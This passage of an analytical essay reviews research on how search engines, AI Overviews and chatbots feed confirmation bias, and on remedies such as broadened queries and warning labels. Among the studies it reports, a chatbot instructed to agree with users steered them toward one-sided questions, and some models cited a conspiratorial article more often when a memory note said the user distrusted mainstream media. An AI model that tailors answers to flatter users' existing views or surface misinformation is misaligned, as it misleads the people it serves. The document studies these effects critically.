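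A simpler explanation for the large gap in overall engagement is that people often reach the news without a search engine. Tech Policy Press quotes the researchers as saying that Google contributes little to engagement with unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going directly to a preferred site. This explains the bottom row of the table but not the middle one, which covers only visits from Google's results. The relevant figure for the role of search is the difference between the first two rows, which is 0.044 in 2018 and 0.059 in 2020.

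Some people also use Google as a shortcut to a favourite site. Someone who types "fox news" and clicks the first link adds a right-leaning site to both exposure and follows. That person chose the source before searching, so neither a slanted question nor a choice among the results was responsible.

These replies resolve most of the conflict. We would expect a small gap between the parties even if wording strongly affected the results of the few queries that take a side. The records do show that wording can have only a limited effect on the range of news sites that partisans see. They provide much less evidence about its effect on someone who asks Google one loaded question and reads the answers.

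### The best case for each explanation

Nobody has ruled out personalisation for everyone. Robertson and colleagues saved the results people saw but did not run the same queries from blank profiles at the same time, so they inferred the absence of personalisation from how similar the results were. One difference in exposure also remained after they accounted for wording. In 2020, people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news than people aged 18 to 24. The cause might be location, since older and younger people tend to live in different places, or something Google knew about them.

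The abortion study raises a more worrying possibility, that personalisation rarely changes the results but makes them worse when it does. Pro-life students got more low-credibility sites for the Planned Parenthood story only when they used their own profiles. A person who gets such results cannot tell that someone else would have got better ones. This argument would be much stronger if another, properly controlled study found the same thing. So far, audits that ran identical searches at the same time have mostly found small differences that had more to do with place than with opinion.

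Wording has the best causal evidence. The tests with blank profiles and automated agents both isolated it, and it changed the results each time. It also acts before people choose any links, by affecting which pages they can choose from. However, people rarely write queries that openly express a belief. The abortion study suggests that neutral-looking words can also carry a belief, which would make the effect more common, but it covered one university and one topic in an exceptional month.

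The choice of links has the best evidence from ordinary life, and some of the clearest concerns unreliable news. In 2020, unreliable news sites appeared on only 0.72 per cent of the average participant's results pages but made up 2.03 per cent of the links the average participant followed. The first figure is a share of pages and the second a share of links, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. Visits to unreliable sites from Google's results were also concentrated among fewer people than exposure was. Just 7.2 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of the visits, while 25.1 per cent accounted for 90 per cent of the exposure.

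In 2018, however, visits were almost as widely spread as exposure, at 28.2 and 31.3 per cent of participants respectively. Between the two elections, the researchers had to change how they recorded visits, so the contrast in 2020 may partly reflect the new method. Robertson and colleagues also caution that their findings do not clear Google of responsibility, since its search results sometimes contained highly partisan and unreliable news.

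### Why the main driver depends on the outcome

Each study's answer depends partly on what it measured. The abortion study and the agent experiment measured lists of results rather than clicks, so neither could have found that the choice of links mattered most. Robertson and colleagues also counted visits unrelated to Google, which increases the role of choice in their largest gap.

Even when the outcome is agreed, each cause doesn't have a fixed share of it, because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, a coffee sceptic might search for caffeine. A neutral query might return five pages that agree with the sceptic and five that don't, while "caffeine health risks" might return nine that agree and one that doesn't. The table shows the share of opened pages that will agree if the sceptic clicks at random, and if the sceptic is twice as likely to open each page that agrees as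 each page that doesn't.

| Query | Clicks at random | Prefers agreeing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 67% |
| Directional | 90% | 95% |

Together, the query and the preference raise the share from 50 to 95 per cent. Counting the query first attributes 40 of the 45 points to it and 5 to the choice of links. Counting the choice of links first attributes 17 points to it and 28 to the query. Both calculations are correct, so neither cause has a single true contribution. The choice of links adds less after the query because a one-sided page leaves little to choose between.

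Which factor matters most also depends on whether we look at one sceptic or the whole public. If everyone prefers agreeing pages but only one person in ten writes a directional query, the choice of links raises the average share of agreeing pages by 15 to 17 points, while wording raises it by only 3 or 4. The choice of links therefore matters most across the population, although wording matters most for the person who typed "caffeine health risks".

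None of the three studies measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. Leung and Urminsky did, but they compared queries rather than search histories or clicking habits. A search that supplies a small part of someone's news may still strongly affect what they believe if they have a question and read the answer closely, whereas twenty visits to a favourite news site may tell them little they didn't already think. Wording may therefore affect what people believe more than it affects which news sites they visit, but no study has compared the effects of personalisation, wording and the choice of links on belief.

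The causes also affect one another over time. Matter and colleagues found that Google was more likely to show a site to a browser that had visited it before, so the link someone chooses today may personalise their later results. People can also change their wording because they are dissatisfied with the results. In Slechten and colleagues' experiment with altered Google rankings, as Habib and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to try another search when the results did not fit their beliefs. Researchers who recorded only the last query would attribute the outcome to its wording, even though the person had already seen links to the other side's pages and decided not to read them.

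## Do AI-written answers weaken the effect or strengthen it?

Readers can skip links they dislike or try another query, but an AI-written answer leaves them less to choose because a language model has already combined material from several pages. Google places such answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1 per cent of visits. Questions that get an Overview may need fewer clicks anyway, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query.

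If people click less, their choice of links matters less. In the earlier example, a coffee sceptic's preference for links that supported their view raised the share of supportive pages they opened from 50 to 67 per cent after a neutral query. An AI answer that summarised the whole results page evenly would bring that share back to 50 per cent. But nine of the ten results for "caffeine health risks" supported the sceptic's view, so 90 per cent of an even summary of those results would still support it. An AI answer can cancel the effect of choosing links, but it can cancel the effect of how the query is worded only if the system does more than summarise the results.

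### How a question becomes an answer

Most search tools that write answers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches first and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Either step can add or remove slant.

The system often begins by rewriting the question as one or more search queries. Google says that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, divides a question into subtopics and searches for them all at once. For "is caffeine bad for you?", the subtopics might be sleep, blood pressure and possible benefits, which would remove much of the slant. If the third subtopic were anxiety instead, the system would run three slanted searches rather than one.

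Next, the system retrieves pages or passages that match these queries, usually by meaning, and picks a few for the model to read. Relevance ranking can carry slant from the queries into this selection, as it does in ordinary search. The reader also doesn't see the pages that were nearly picked, which an ordinary results list would show further down.

Finally, the model writes the answer. Its input includes the user's original question as well as the passages, and in a conversation it usually includes the earlier questions and answers too. Given the same balanced passages, the model could open with "Yes, caffeine can raise your blood pressure" or with a sentence about both sides. A system can therefore search neutrally and still give a slanted answer, or find slanted pages and add the missing side from what the model learned in training.

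### The first tests, on ChatGPT and Bing

Leung and Urminsky tested the writing step almost by itself, using ChatGPT 3.5, which answered from its training without searching the web. They randomly assigned 774 people to read its answer to one of two opposite queries on one of four topics. The table compares the differences in belief, again as Cohen's *d*, with those from the Google experiments on the same queries.

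| Opposite queries | Google | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy is good / bad | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Caffeine health benefits / risks | 1.08 | 0.1 (as printed) |
| Gas prices will go up / down | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates will go up / down | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Either the *d* of 0.1 reported for caffeine or its significance level must be wrong. With about 97 people in each group, a *d* of at least 0.1 would occur by chance about half the time, but the paper reports *p* below 0.001 for all four topics. *d* would have to be at least about 0.48 to reach that level. The printed figure may be missing a digit.

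ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Beliefs about the other three topics, nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, still moved towards the query by about half a standard deviation. For nuclear energy, Google's effect was much larger, so mentioning the other side may have weakened ChatGPT's effect there. The differences for gas prices and crime were smaller and could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because Leung and Urminsky ran the Google and ChatGPT experiments on separate groups of people.

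They also tried an early version of Microsoft's Bing that used the language model GPT-4 and rewrote queries before searching. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". This kind of rewriting removes the slant before the search begins, but Bing did not do it consistently. When 296 people used Bing to look up caffeine, their beliefs again differed depending on the query.

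Both products are now several generations old, so these figures describe past versions. They still show that adding a sentence about the other side is not enough to make two opposite answers equivalent, and that a system can recognise a loaded query and broaden it. Leung and Urminsky later built a chatbot that always gave broad answers, which is better discussed with the remedies.

### People put more of their opinions into a conversation

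An AI tool can also change the questions people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, gave each of 115 Americans one of three controversial topics, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Each person made at least three searches and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, some used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on 47 documents per topic, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

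The researchers scored each person by the share of queries that fitted their prior belief minus the share that went against it. The average was 1.5 per cent with ordinary search, 15.0 per cent with the chatbot and 16.2 per cent with the chatbot that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each, so every two chatbot users together asked roughly one more question that agreed with their beliefs than disagreed. Chatbot users also wrote longer questions that often contained an argument, which is hard to fit into a keyword search. One participant, for example, complained about greedy colleges before asking about student debt.

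The extra slant in the questions did not change people's stated beliefs, which barely moved in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, the chatbot users more strongly favoured the one that matched their views. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for people who had used ordinary search. This is hard to reconcile with the unchanged attitudes. The result needs to be replicated, because each group had fewer than 41 people and the study tested six outcomes.

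In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot by removing the documents on one side and instructing the model to favour the other. They recruited 148 new people for the slanted versions and used the chatbot groups from the first experiment as the neutral comparison.

| | Agreed with the user | Neutral | Disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards prior belief | 43% | 16% | 12% |
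| Lean of essay towards prior belief | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift towards prior belief (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A chatbot that agreed with people led them to ask many more questions that favoured their own side. Some of this may be politeness more than bias. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot. Even so, the chatbot's answer had influenced the next question, so the slant could build up over a conversation.

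The change in belief was small, and the difference from the neutral group fell just short of statistical significance. A disagreeing chatbot made essays more balanced but hardly changed people's questions or beliefs. People noticed slant mainly when it went against their views. They rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one, so users may be poor judges of whether a chatbot is slanted toward their views.

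### What Google's summaries do now

AI answers have since become an ordinary part of search. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. Of the 5,000 that real users had typed, 51.5 per cent produced an AI Overview. Chapekis and colleagues had found 18 per cent nine months earlier, but they counted every search their panel made, including repeated ones, so the difference is not an exact measure of growth. Overviews appeared more often for long queries and for questions. Google produced one for 86 per cent of a set of real questions and for 77 per cent of the same questions shortened to keywords. The opinionated full sentences that people type into a chatbot are therefore also the kind of query most likely to get a written answer from Google.

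On average, only 18 per cent of the pages that appeared in either the Overview's sources or the ordinary results appeared in both, so the summary does not simply condense the list beneath it. The Overviews also relied less on well-known sites. The top ordinary result came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 53 per cent of queries, compared with 40 per cent for the Overview's first source. This could affect slant, because a site's reputation is one of the things that can outweigh a query's wording. If an AI system gives reputation less weight, the wording may count for more. Grossman and colleagues did not test this directly, but we clearly can't learn what an Overview draws on from audits of ordinary results.

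They did test small changes that didn't affect the meaning, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. The table gives the rank-biased overlap between two lists of sources, where 1 means the lists are identical.

| | AI Overview | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Same query, run twice | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Query with a cosmetic change | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The ordinary results were more consistent in both rows, and the cosmetic change reduced consistency more for the Overviews. When the Overviews' sources changed, their text tended to change too. This variation makes confirmation bias harder to measure, though it isn't itself confirmation bias, because whether someone types an apostrophe doesn't depend on their beliefs. If someone asks Google whether Sheffield is safe and then whether it is unsafe, and gets two different Overviews, part of the difference would have appeared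 even if they had repeated the first question. A sound test needs repeated runs of each wording, just as tests of personalisation need identical control accounts.

On a set of debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming, 33.4 per cent of the Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with only 5.6 per cent of answers from Google's chatbot model Gemini. A direct answer can be reasonable. One of the questions was whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and many readers would find a list of pros and cons odd. The figure also doesn't show whether the Overviews favour the view implied by the question, because the researchers did not ask each question in its opposite form. A system that said yes to both "should we restrict meat?" and "should we leave meat alone?" would feed confirmation bias, but one that gave a consistent answer would not.

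Confident prose could also make people believe a slanted answer more readily. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on 11,000 real queries and report that search-based answers cut hedging by up to 60 per cent while keeping the language of confidence. Their word counts suggest a smaller shift towards confidence, because words expressing certainty also became rarer. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5 per cent of the text from a GPT model without web search and 1.0 per cent of the AI Overviews, while words expressing certainty fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per cent. The ratio of tentative to certain words therefore changed only from 2.5:1 to about 2:1. They also found that the summaries under-represented negatively framed sources even after citing them, which is more relevant to slant. An answer about the risks of caffeine might then be milder than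 the pages it cites.

### Does a loaded question get a loaded answer?

*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026), from Queensland University of Technology, is the closest thing to a test of directional queries on AI Overviews. It compares neutral queries with ones that implied belief in a conspiracy, using a week of Google results from January 2026. One set of queries was about "chemtrails", the idea that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to modify the weather. The other was about "15-minute cities", an urban planning model that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents.

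Loaded and neutral queries produced notably different AI Overviews, especially when the wording came from a less familiar part of the theory, as in "15 minute city segregation". The Overviews usually still rejected the conspiracy theory, even when the query assumed it, but often only by remarking that the idea was misinformation. On chemtrails, an old theory that Google had already dealt with in its ordinary results, they devoted little space to conspiracy claims. On 15-minute cities, 12.5 per cent of the Overviews treated false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. That figure combines loaded and neutral queries, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from wording.

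The pattern fits that of data voids, where searching for an unusual phrase leads to pages by the people who use it. It also shows why a two-sided answer doesn't always help. Adding the other side improves a one-sided answer about caffeine, but it gives a plot that doesn't exist some credibility. In reply to the study, Google said that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This is a fair description of relevance ranking, and it means the company does not assume the summary should correct the query's slant.

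Laboratory tests hold the evidence fixed and change only the question. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) starts with 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one, a customer wants to know how to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The right label is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The test asks whether this is a courts question and whether it is a consumer question, and also asks both in the negative ("This is not a consumer question, correct?"). Other versions add a true but misleading detail, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop. A model that just agrees with the question will get some versions right and others wrong.

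Nine open models often did well on average, yet almost never answered every version of a case correctly. That doesn't prove that framing caused the errors, because each yes-or-no case had at least 54 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get every version right in at most about 6 per cent of cases. The relevant comparison for confirmation bias is between questions that name the right answer and questions that name a wrong one. The models were fairly small (up to 70 billion parameters) and had no web search, so large search products could do better or worse.

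Health questions allow a more realistic test, because many have an answer that doctors agree on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) wrote three versions of each question, one that assumed the right answer, one that assumed the wrong one and one that assumed neither. They gave language models fixed sets of documents, some helpful, some harmful and some that a language model had written to mislead. Because the documents were fixed, the wording of a question could affect only how the models wrote their answers. Misleading documents made the answers much less accurate, but the models could still reach the right answer when the set also included helpful documents.

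So the search step may matter even more than the writing. If a loaded health query finds only bad pages, the model has little to correct them with, but even one good page can help a great deal. For everyday questions about caffeine, the usual problem is that the pages may all be accurate but present only one side. A test built around false documents doesn't measure how well models notice missing information.

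None of these tests measured what people believed afterwards. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) says researchers have hardly explored how much users reinforce their own confirmation bias through language models. Nobody has repeated Leung and Urminsky's test of the whole chain with a current AI product.

### A newspaper's readers had more topics in common

Some of the best evidence against the fear of narrowing comes from an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*). Both groups could search the same archive, but one saw only ordinary results, while the other also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles.

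The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and called the 14 that reached the most readers "shared information". Readers with AI answers consumed 69 per cent more shared information, but the ten most popular topics' share of what the average reader consumed fell from 41 to 37 per cent, so attention also spread to less popular topics.

The totals explain the apparent conflict between these two findings. Each article a reader opened and each AI answer on the screen counted as one unit, divided between its topics.

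| Average units per reader | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Total | 1.36 | 2.48 |

Readers consumed more of both shared and unshared material, so they had more in common even though the shared part fell from 50 to 46 per cent of the total.

The experiment counted an AI answer as consumed once the page displayed it, whether or not anyone read it, so the rise in consumption shows that more appeared in front of people, not necessarily that they read more. Consumption of articles rose by only 6 per cent, so more than nine tenths of the increase came from the answers. If we count only articles, the share of readers who reached a shared topic fell slightly, from 36.9 to 35.1 per cent. People with AI answers searched 29 per cent more often, so the answers evidently did not put them off. But the consumption total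 combines glances at summaries with ten-minute reads of articles, which are very different.

Topic diversity also differs from viewpoint diversity. Suppose one reader asks why nuclear energy is good, another asks why it is bad, and each gets an answer that agrees with the question. Their topics overlap perfectly under this measure because both read about energy, even though they read opposite cases. A third reader who sees both cases scores no higher for diversity than either of them. Lee and colleagues inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited and did not analyse its text. They warn that a summary can cover many topics and still favour one account or hide a disagreement.

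The experiment is evidence against one version of Pariser's worry, that AI search will leave people with no subjects in common. But it provides little evidence about the narrow search effect, which concerns what people learn about a subject they have already chosen. The articles also all came from one newspaper, which probably has a smaller range of opinion than the web.

### When the system remembers who is asking

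Audits of ordinary search mostly found that Google gave people with different politics much the same results. But many AI tools keep notes on a user from earlier conversations and give them to the model along with a new question. The model could then tailor its answer to the user even if the search itself is the same for everybody.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated this step. He gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, with articles from three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning publishers, and one article containing a false or conspiratorial claim. Only the memory changed, which was either empty or a single sentence such as "The user identifies as a Republican". Over 3,000 runs, he recorded which sources each model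 cited.

A memory that the user liked reading a certain publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for publishers on the left or in the centre, and by 39 points for those on the right. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a right-leaning publisher went from appearing in 24 per cent of answers to 78 per cent. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered.

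Memories about politics had a smaller effect. When the note said that the user was a Republican, the first three citations shifted to the right, the equivalent of swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The note for a Democrat shifted them less, to the left, and the change was not statistically significant. All six models had leaned left to begin with, so the Republican note often made the sources more balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol shifted the most, from −0.36 to about −0.12 on a scale where 0 is an even split, so a Republican reader would still have seen slightly more sources from the left than from the right.

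A note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 percentage points across the six models. Most of the rise came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 24 to 54 per cent. Anthropic's other two models were Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 6 to 20 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The three OpenAI models never cited the article. Hagar counted citations but did not score what the answers said, so some of the citations may have been there to refute the article.

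His test used an open research tool with one memory placed directly before the question. A commercial product may store a hundred facts about a user and use none of them for a given search, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. Someone who has told an assistant which newspaper they like may be glad to see it cited. But they may have mentioned it while asking for something to read on a train, without expecting it to affect an answer about election fraud a month later.

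The companies disclose that they use personal information, but not how much it changes an answer. Google tells users in *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* that their saved history helps to tailor Search. Results can still differ between users who turn off personalised recommendations, because Google continues to use location, language, type of device and current searches. Google announced in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* that paying subscribers could choose to connect their Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode. Human reviewers see some of the resulting data, which Google says includes inferences from relevant emails and files. OpenAI's products can also use saved information about the user. Hagar notes that the memory settings in commercial products rarely give full control over the underlying system.

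Emails can reveal a diagnosis or a donation to a political party that the user never mentioned in a search. It is uncertain whether a model would use such hints. Hagar also tried notes describing the user as a college professor or a real estate broker, jobs each strongly associated with one party in America, and neither significantly changed the sources.

An assistant's memory matters for confirmation bias mainly when people ask neutral questions, as three quarters did in the caffeine survey. An assistant that remembers someone's worries about coffee could slant its answer to "caffeine and health" even though the query is neutral.

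## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Some remedies change what a system returns, as Leung and Urminsky's broad-answer chatbot does. Others leave the results alone and either encourage people to search more carefully or add labels so that they choose different links. In the experiments so far, changing the results has worked better than coaching the searcher, but it requires someone to decide what to show people instead of what they asked for.

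### Asking people to search more carefully

The simplest advice is to search again. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people rate how healthy caffeine is, search Google in their own words and rate it again. Half of them did a second search before the final rating. The correlation between first and final ratings was 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two, so the extra search did not make people's final ratings depend less on their first ones. But with only about 65 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The reported *p* of 0.08 is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.16. The experiment also can't rule out a small benefit. The second search may not have helped because people asked much the same thing twice.

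Thinking about the opposite query worked better. Leung and Urminsky told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before giving their ratings, half of them considered how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query. The others considered this only afterward.

| When people considered the opposite query | Searched for benefits | Searched for risks | Gap |
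|---|---|---|---|
| After rating caffeine | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Before searching | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

The question roughly halved the gap, with each group ending up 0.40 of a point nearer the other. Some of this reduction may have occurred because the question hinted at what the researchers were studying. Participants had to use an assigned query, so the experiment shows that people can discount one-sided results but didn't test whether they would write a broader query themselves. Outside the experiment, nobody asks people the question before each search, and if a search engine did, they would probably soon stop reading it.

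Bink and colleagues tested a chatbot that coached people on how to check sources but did not answer the question itself. They gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results, a second also had an AI summary that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and a third had the wrong summary and the chatbot. In the first group, 65.9 per cent answered correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent in the second and 52.2 per cent in the third. The 9-point difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

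People also spent about three minutes talking to the coach, and only 42 per cent of them then opened any search result, compared with 85 per cent of those who had ordinary results. Some participants liked being made to think, but one called it "tedious and time consuming, frustrating". Most participants knew little about the questions beforehand, so the experiment tested resistance to wrong answers more than to their own beliefs. Still, it shows a problem for any remedy that relies on effort. Elsweiler and colleagues' search tips, which took much less time, did not significantly improve the sources people found.

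### Changing the results without changing the query

Leung and Urminsky also tried letting people type any query and changing the results they saw. They asked 333 people to research the health effects of caffeine on a custom search engine like the one in their food experiment. Whatever people typed, the engine showed them results for one of four queries at random: their own, one about caffeine's risks, one about its benefits, or the broad query "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the results about benefits rated caffeine highest, followed by those who saw the results for the broad query. People who saw the results about risks or for their own queries rated it lowest. This fits Leung and Urminsky's separate finding that the most common caffeine searches on Google tend to return more negative results than the broad query.

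Leung and Urminsky also tested a less drastic change than replacing all of someone's results. They showed 193 people either the top ten results for their own query or a mixed list, which alternated the top five results for their own query with the top five for "caffeine health risks and benefits".

Suppose a coffee sceptic types "caffeine health risks", and every result for that query has a slant of −1. The top five results for the broad query are three balanced pages, one page on benefits, and one page on risks. If no page appears in both lists and the sceptic's own results go first, the mixed list looks like this.

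| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | own | broad | own | broad | own | broad | own | broad | own | broad |
| Slant | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The sceptic's list has an average slant of −0.5, half of what it would have been without mixing. A coffee lover whose own results all have a slant of +1 would get a list averaging +0.5, so the difference between the two averages shrinks from 2 to 1. The two lists would also share five pages. But some slant remains, and it is stronger for someone who reads only the top of the page, since the sceptic's first three results average −0.67.

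The rule requires only a second query, which somebody has to write. It can be applied without knowing what the searcher believes or which side any page is on. The drawback is that it removes the sixth to tenth results for the searcher's own query from the page.

Leung and Urminsky also tried broader results on a question with political overtones, whether thinking abilities decline with age. They chose it when critics were calling President Biden too old for office, but did not mention him. One experiment compared search results for people's own queries with a list that combined positive and negative views of ageing. Another compared two chatbots built on ChatGPT, which both answered the person's own question in about 250 words. One was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. In the table, a higher rating means a more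 positive view of caffeine or of ageing.

| Experiment | People | Own query or narrow answer | Broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed list, caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Combined list, ageing | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Chatbot, ageing | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The two on ageing are well beyond what chance would produce, but the result for the mixed list is much less secure (*p* = 0.036). Google's results stopped loading during that experiment, so Leung and Urminsky could not recruit as many people as planned, and they no longer count the experiment as preregistered. The chatbot is probably the easiest of the three to implement, since a company would only have to change its instructions to the model.

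### A higher average is not an open mind

In all three experiments, the broader version raised people's average rating by half a point or a little more. This shows that it changed beliefs, but not that it made people less attached to their earlier beliefs. In the experiment with four lists, the list about benefits also raised the average, even though it wasn't broader.

Suppose coffee sceptics start at 3 and coffee lovers at 5. If a new list moves both groups up by half a point, the average rises from 4 to 4.5, but they still disagree by 2 points. If the list instead moves the sceptics up and the lovers down by half a point each, their disagreement halves and the average stays at 4. Comparing only the averages would count the first list as a success and miss the effect of the second.

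The better evidence that a remedy brings people with different beliefs closer together comes from the earlier experiment, in which replacing the person's query with a broad one reduced the slope from prior to post-search belief. That slope measures how much of people's original disagreement remains. Leung and Urminsky report no such slope for the mixed list or the chatbot, so it is still a guess that these milder remedies have the same effect. The guess is reasonable for the mixed list, since half of its results come from a broad query.

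### Labels, warnings and hidden results

Another approach keeps all the results and tries to influence which ones people open. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, tested this on 328 people with strong views about milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Each person saw 12 results in random order, six on each side. For one group, the page hid the four results that most strongly supported the person's view, each behind a warning about confirmation bias with a button to reveal the result. For a second group, the page hid four random results in the same way. A third group saw an ordinary page.

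People who saw the ordinary page made 58 per cent of their clicks on results they agreed with, compared with 34 per cent when the page hid agreeing results. This drop is weak evidence that the warning worked, because people avoided hidden results just as much when they were chosen at random. In both groups, hidden results made up a third of the list and got about 10 per cent of the clicks.

Most of the effect could come from people not bothering to press a button to see the hidden results, and the warning itself may not have changed anyone's preferences. With four agreeing results hidden, two of the visible results agreed with the person and six didn't. If people gave 10 per cent of their clicks to hidden results and otherwise preferred agreeing results exactly as much as on the ordinary page, agreeing results would get about 38 per cent of all clicks, close to the 34 per cent that Rieger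 and colleagues observed.

*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 307 new people and added pages that showed the warning without hiding the result.

| Page | Clicks on agreeing results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% |
| Warning on agreeing results, visible | 41% |
| Warning on agreeing results, hidden | 34% |
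| Warning on random results, hidden | 56% |

A visible warning seems to achieve much of the reduction that hiding results does. The evidence for the warning is weaker, because Rieger and colleagues report a significant difference from the ordinary page only for the hidden version. More than half of the people who saw pages with hidden results never pressed the button. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, and that designers should prefer methods that leave the choice to the reader. This seems right, particularly as anyone could use the same method to bury results for other reasons.

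None of the warnings detectably affected how much people's attitudes changed. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) similarly found that labels changed what people clicked without clearly changing their opinions. They showed 203 people with strong views search results marked "against", "neutral" or "in favor", and those people opened a wider range of pages than people whose results had no labels. Highlighting the words behind each label also led to more varied clicks than an ordinary results page did.

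Labels on a real search engine would sometimes be wrong. Wu and colleagues used a language model to assign them, and it scored 0.72 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1). However, participants saw only results that the model had labelled correctly. To warn people about results that agree with their beliefs, the engine would also need to know what each person believes. Rieger and colleagues argued in 2021 that collecting and storing this information would conflict with European data protection law. They suggested that the engine could instead ask for a person's consent and respond to their clicks during a single search session.

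Warnings can also describe the list as a whole. Epstein and colleagues repeated their test of slanted rankings in three experiments on the 2015 British election, with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Without a warning, the slanted order increased the number of people who chose the favoured candidate by 39.0 per cent. A banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured reduced the increase to 22.1 per cent, and adding a mark beside each result to show whom it favoured reduced it to 13.8 per cent. People who saw the warnings also spent more time on lower-ranked results.

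Without a warning, people who noticed that the ranking was biased moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't, perhaps because they took the bias as a sign that the candidate was better. Only a list that alternated between the two candidates removed the effect entirely. Such a list favours neither candidate, so this result is nearly true by definition, but it shows that even a detailed warning leaves some influence in place. An exact warning also requires someone to have rated every page, and a search engine with those ratings could reorder the list instead.

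### Does showing people the other side drive them away?

The opposite risk is that people who see too much of the other side will stop reading. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) gave 257 people with strong opinions search results that leaned slightly or heavily against their views, with or without labels. People could search as often as they liked, but 49 (19 per cent) never opened a result. About 65 per cent of those 49 had results that leaned heavily against their views. Since the groups were roughly equal in size, about a quarter of the people given those results opened none, compared with about one in eight of the others.

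Cau and Tintarev suggest that this could be a backfire effect, in which people reject contrary information and hold on to their own view. But opening no results is weak evidence of that, because someone who leaves without clicking may be offended, persuaded or just keen to finish a paid task. In the 2024 experiment on warnings, people who clicked on nothing moved away from their original view by 1.01 points on average, slightly more than the 0.84 points among people who did click. Those who didn't click may have learned enough from the titles and snippets. Some movement is also normal in any group chosen for its strong opinions, because a few people will have overstated theirs the first time.

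In Cau and Tintarev's planned analysis, labels did not significantly increase the variety of pages people opened. The increase was significant when the researchers excluded the 49 people who had opened nothing. However, the type of list may have affected who opened something, so the remaining groups in that analysis might no longer be comparable.

The experiment therefore shows a risk of overcorrecting. Heavily opposing lists also made clicks less varied, because people mostly opened what they were shown. A mixed list, which keeps half of the person's own results, is much less likely to put people off, although nobody has tested it on people with strong opinions.

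### What if someone really wants to know the risks?

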